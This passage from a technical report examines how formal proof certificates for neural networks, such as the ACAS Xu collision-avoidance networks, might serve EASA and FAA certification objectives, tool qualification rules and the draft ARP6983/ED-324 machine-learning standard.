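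The C code is easiest to match to a query if it is plain, with each layer written as a loop that adds its terms in a fixed order. General-purpose software for running networks is much harder to match. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that such software may merge layers, choose a convolution method according to the workload, or run additions in parallel in an unpredictable order. Verifying the C code itself would avoid the matching problem, but the same paper reports that existing software verifiers have difficulty with the size and complexity of neural network code.

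Testing on the aircraft's computer can support the argument. The applicant can run the network on many inputs, calculate the exact value of every unit separately, and compare the results. A missing constant, an old set of weights or an unexpected number format would probably show up quickly. A single difference larger than the assumed rounding error would disprove the assumption, but passing tests can't prove it for every input. Jia and Rinard found failures with a search aimed at the edge of the property, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to reach.

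DO-333 expects some of this testing, and Joyce says that some testing is always necessary, however much an applicant uses formal methods. If tests contribute to showing that the executable code meets its requirements, the applicant must measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. For a network written as loops, this measure is easy to satisfy and reveals little, because almost any input runs nearly every line. The subgroup that wrote DO-333 considered it impractical to combine proofs and tests when measuring the coverage of one component. An applicant who proves some of a network's requirements and tests the rest should therefore plan to measure coverage from tests alone.

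## What have aviation authorities said about formal proofs for neural networks?

EASA considers formal methods a promising way to show that a neural network is robust, but its objectives for verifying networks do not mention proof certificates. Its closest statement, from September 2026, is that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified, but this was about a different kind of tool. The FAA has published a plan for developing assurance methods. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard on machine learning, but its first issue will exclude the most critical systems.

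### EASA's guidance and the rules to follow

The most detailed text is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024). Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. The paper sets numbered objectives and, for many of them, describes an "anticipated" means of compliance, a method EASA expects to accept. EASA calls the objectives usable but not definitive, and can refer to them in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

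In November 2025, EASA published a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference base this rulemaking on Issue 2, so the objectives in that paper are a reasonable guide to what applicants will face. A second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply the specifications to each aviation domain, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving in that direction.

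EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate with little or no human involvement.

### Which objectives a proof could serve

EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version converted to run on the aircraft's computer. It sets similar objectives for both. Several of these objectives refer to the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work.

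| Objective | What the applicant must verify | Method EASA anticipates | What a checked certificate could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | The trained model meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements | Proof of any requirement that engineers can write as a property |
| LM-12 | The trained model is stable throughout its domain when inputs fluctuate | Verification cases, including edge cases | Proof for every input in a region |
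| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a promising addition | Proof that no input in a stated set causes a violation |
| IMP-06 | Conversion and optimisation have not harmed the model's properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods | Proof of the same property for the inference model |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | The inference model is stable and robust | Verification and test cases | The same as for LM-12 and LM-13, if the query describes the inference model |
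| IMP-11 | The model meets its requirements once integrated | Tests, including on the target computer | Supporting evidence only |

The last column is an inference from the objectives. EASA mentions formal methods under only two of the objectives in the table, LM-13 and IMP-06.

For LM-13, EASA adds that formal methods appear limited to "local evaluations", meaning proofs about small regions around particular inputs. This is fair for proofs about camera images but too pessimistic for ACAS Xu, where a single query can cover a wide range of distances, angles and speeds.

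The difference matters most for LM-12, because EASA wants stability verified across the whole domain. An applicant could divide the domain into small boxes and prove for each that the output varies by no more than some amount δ. The boxes would have to overlap by at least the size of the expected fluctuation, or two neighbouring inputs might not share a box. With five inputs and 20 slices per input, this takes 3.2 million boxes, each with its own certificate. For the smallest Collins Aerospace network, which has 400 inputs, halving each input's range would give more than 10¹²⁰ boxes.

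The same property can be expressed as a single query using two copies of the network. The verifier searches for two inputs x and x′ that differ by at most ε but whose outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that no such pair exists, the network is stable throughout the domain. Using two copies doubles the size of the problem, to 600 ReLU units for ACAS Xu.

An applicant cannot prove that a useful network for choosing between advisories never changes its advice under small input fluctuations. If ACAS Xu advises a left turn for one input and a right turn for another, the advice must change somewhere between them, and a tiny fluctuation at that point can change it. The applicant could instead prove that small fluctuations change the scores behind the advice only slightly, or that the advice is stable except where two scores are nearly equal.

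EASA describes one use of formal methods in more detail. A tool could search for inputs that make the network fail, and engineers would add those inputs to the training data and retrain the network. This use needs no certificates, but any certificates the applicant already has for the old network would not apply to the retrained one.

IMP-06 may be the better place to use certificates. The applicant first lists the properties that must still hold after conversion to the inference model. EASA expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary and gives formal methods as its example. If the applicant builds a query from the deployed weights and allows for rounding, an accepted certificate shows directly that the inference model has the property.

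Such a proof would matter in practice because EASA lets applicants make optimisations at this stage, such as using Winograd convolution or choosing a number format, provided they don't affect the model's behaviour beyond the expected tolerances. Jia and Rinard found misclassified images that a verifier had ruled out, most often with Winograd convolution. Quantisation and pruning, which change the model more, belong to an earlier objective, LM-06, and the applicant must assess their effect before verifying the trained model.

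### Why a proof earns less credit for a network than for code

A conventional function that computes the absolute value of a number x might be required to return a result that is never negative and always equals either x or −x. Only one result meets this requirement for each x, so if the source code is proved to meet it, testing that code cannot reveal a wrong answer. This is why a proof can replace some tests under DO-333.

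A network that always estimates a component's remaining life as 100 hours is perfectly robust, since no change to the sensor readings alters its answer. It also satisfies a requirement that the estimate never rises as wear increases. A verifier could prove both properties immediately, but the network would still be useless, or dangerous if the component had only ten hours left.

A robustness proof establishes one property of the trained function, not compliance with a full set of requirements. Developers of conventional software break down the requirements until each piece of code has its own, and then trace the code back to them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on their draft standard, explains that this is not possible for a neural network because a machine produces the low-level design, which can't be traced directly to functional needs. An applicant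 can prove every property that engineers write down and still not know whether those properties together describe the intended function.

ACAS Xu is a partial exception. Its networks approximate a precomputed table of scores, so an applicant could try to prove that a network stays within a stated tolerance of the table. That requirement would be much closer to complete. Most networks have no such reference, and engineers usually train a network because they lack one.

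EASA instead relies heavily on measured performance. Objective LM-09 calls for an evaluation on test data, and LM-04 for a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error in development and the error in operation. One bound that EASA gives is

gap < √((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex a function the model can represent, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Suppose d is 100,000, N is a million and δ is 5%. The bound is then about 0.55, so a network that made no errors in training might still be wrong more than half the time in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, and suggests bounds that depend on the test data instead. By one standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality,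 about 18,000 independent test cases put the measured error rate within one percentage point of the true rate, with 95% confidence.

Unlike these statistical bounds, a formal proof covers every input in a set, including rare ones that 18,000 tests would probably miss. But it cannot establish accuracy, because the query contains no right answers to compare with the network's outputs. An applicant should therefore expect to need the performance evaluation even with a certificate.

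### What EASA says about tools

Objective LM-03 ties qualification of the training environment to the credit that the applicant wants to claim from it, which has to be put on record. Qualification under DO-330 also depends on what the applicant claims. But a verifier that runs after training isn't obviously part of the training environment. For the software that implements the model, EASA points to AMC 20-115D and, through it, to DO-178C and DO-330. The objectives for the trained model come before implementation, so an applicant who offers a certificate for LM-12 should ask EASA which tool rules apply.

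EASA (2026) addressed the principle more directly in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, which proposed a risk-based test of whether a tool needs qualification. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need it. If an organisation relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

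Among EASA's statements on AI, this recent one comes closest to endorsing the checker route. It is limited as a precedent because it appears in a conference paper, not a rule, and because it concerns AI-based tools, whereas verifiers such as Marabou are conventional programs. Still, it would be odd for EASA to demand more of a conventional program than of an AI-based one, and the statement is consistent with the exemption in section 12.2.1 of DO-178C.

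A real case would probably depend on how EASA interprets "fully" and "independently". PICID's output is not fully verified as long as its simplification step goes unrecorded. It would be hard to count Marabou's built-in checker as independent, because it is part of the verifier. EASA does not explain how it would judge either word, or whether a program may do the verifying.

### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

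The joint standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is meant to fill the gap between existing standards for aircraft systems and those for conventional software and hardware. The August 2025 presentation on the seventh draft calls the approach performance-based and treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at set thresholds and acceptable error. It does not mention formal methods or proof certificates.

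The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment. This restriction suits proof certificates, because a network that kept learning in flight would invalidate them. Applicants will not be able to use it for anything above design assurance level C (major).

That limit weakens the regulatory case for a certificate checker. The checker saves the most paperwork at TQL-4. DO-178C requires TQL-4 of verification tools only at levels A and B, and the first issue of the new standard excludes both levels. Unless the new standard changes those tool levels, an applicant at level C could qualify the verifier itself at TQL-5.

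The draft also defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. The applicant treats the constituent as a single unit for assurance. For ACAS Xu, it would presumably include the code that converts a distance in feet into the network's input. A certificate about the network alone doesn't cover that code, so the applicant must either verify the conversion separately or include it in the query.

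Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In its annual report that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The new target is the end of 2026, according to workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems (*Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling*, 2026). A second issue will add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

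### The FAA's position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains how the agency plans to develop assurance methods within existing safety requirements. It doesn't set numbered objectives as EASA does, so an applicant in the United States has less to match a proof certificate against.

FAA-sponsored research suggests one possible way to structure a certification argument. Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, tried an approach called Overarching Properties on a system that uses AI to help align an aircraft with the runway. The applicant argues that the product has three properties, rather than working through a long list of objectives. The defined behaviour must be what the users need (intent), the product must behave as defined (correctness), and anything beyond the definition must do no unacceptable harm (innocuity). A certificate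 would fit naturally under correctness, but it would not help with intent, because a proof cannot show that the property being proved is the right one.

Another American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates current verification methods. According to its summary, it is still uncertain how to certify networks confidently for uses such as collision avoidance.

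### Projects in which authorities looked at formal methods

The closest collaboration was ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), a project by EASA and Collins Aerospace under an innovation partnership contract. In their April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they wrote that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They recommended no specific tools.

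The test case was a network that estimates remaining useful life, as do the networks Collins contributed to the verification competition. The team checked stability, robustness and monotonicity (that the estimate moves in the right direction). In a presentation to formal methods researchers, Collins Aerospace (2023) said one of the project's goals was to propose, with EASA's validation, using formal methods for a set of key certification objectives. The project shows that EASA's specialists have examined formal evidence about an industrial network and found it relevant. But they were not deciding whether to approve a product, so they did not have to settle whether the verifier's verdicts were trustworthy enough.

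EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project chose drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of its three use cases. The project also referred to ForMuLA's finding that formal methods are an efficient way to meet certification objectives. EASA intends the final report, which covers model robustness among other topics, to support its rulemaking and its work with EUROCAE.

EASA has also studied a runway landing aid with the Swiss company Daedalean. Their joint work, which continued in *CoDANN II* (2021), produced a W-shaped development process. Engineers train and verify the model in the first half of the W, then convert it for the aircraft and verify it again in the second. This is why the concept paper has separate objectives for the trained and inference models. Landing guidance is a harder case for certificates than ACAS Xu because its input is a camera image.

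EASA stated in its 2023 AI roadmap that certification projects were already using its first two concept papers through special conditions. A special condition is an extra requirement that an authority sets for one product when the existing rules don't adequately cover a new feature. There appears to be no public account of an authority reviewing a formal proof about a neural network in one of these projects, or of what the authority asked about the tool that produced the proof.

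### How an applicant raises a new method

Because there is no settled rule, an applicant has to agree on the method with the authority for each project. EASA usually does this through a certification review item, a document that records an issue needing special treatment and how EASA and the applicant resolve it. EASA lists these items in the concept paper as a way to apply its objectives to a project. The FAA's equivalent is an issue paper, which sets out the question, the agency's and applicant's positions, and the conclusion. Both documents usually stay between the authority and the applicant, so a company that gets a proof certificate accepted may leave no precedent that others can read.

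The applicant can start earlier and less formally. Partnership contracts like the one behind ForMuLA let a company explore a method with EASA before any product depends on it. In its September 2026 paper, EASA also advises authorities to hold early, non-binding technical exchanges to avoid surprises late in certification. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a certification path early in development. The FAA also said it would be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel.

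The agreed method then goes into the planning documents, which for conventional software means the plan for software aspects of certification. EASA's concept paper also mentions a plan for learning aspects of certification. An applicant could use the learning plan to state which properties the certificates will prove and which objectives they support. The applicant could then use the software plan to explain why the verifier needs no qualification and how the project will qualify the checker.

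A narrow first proposal is more likely to get a clear answer. For example, the applicant could offer certificates for one objective, such as the stability of the inference model, while still running all the tests that EASA anticipates. The authority could then examine the checker and the query without having to decide which tests a proof can replace. The applicant should raise the proposal before choosing the network's architecture, because a checker for ReLU networks won't work for a network with sigmoid units.
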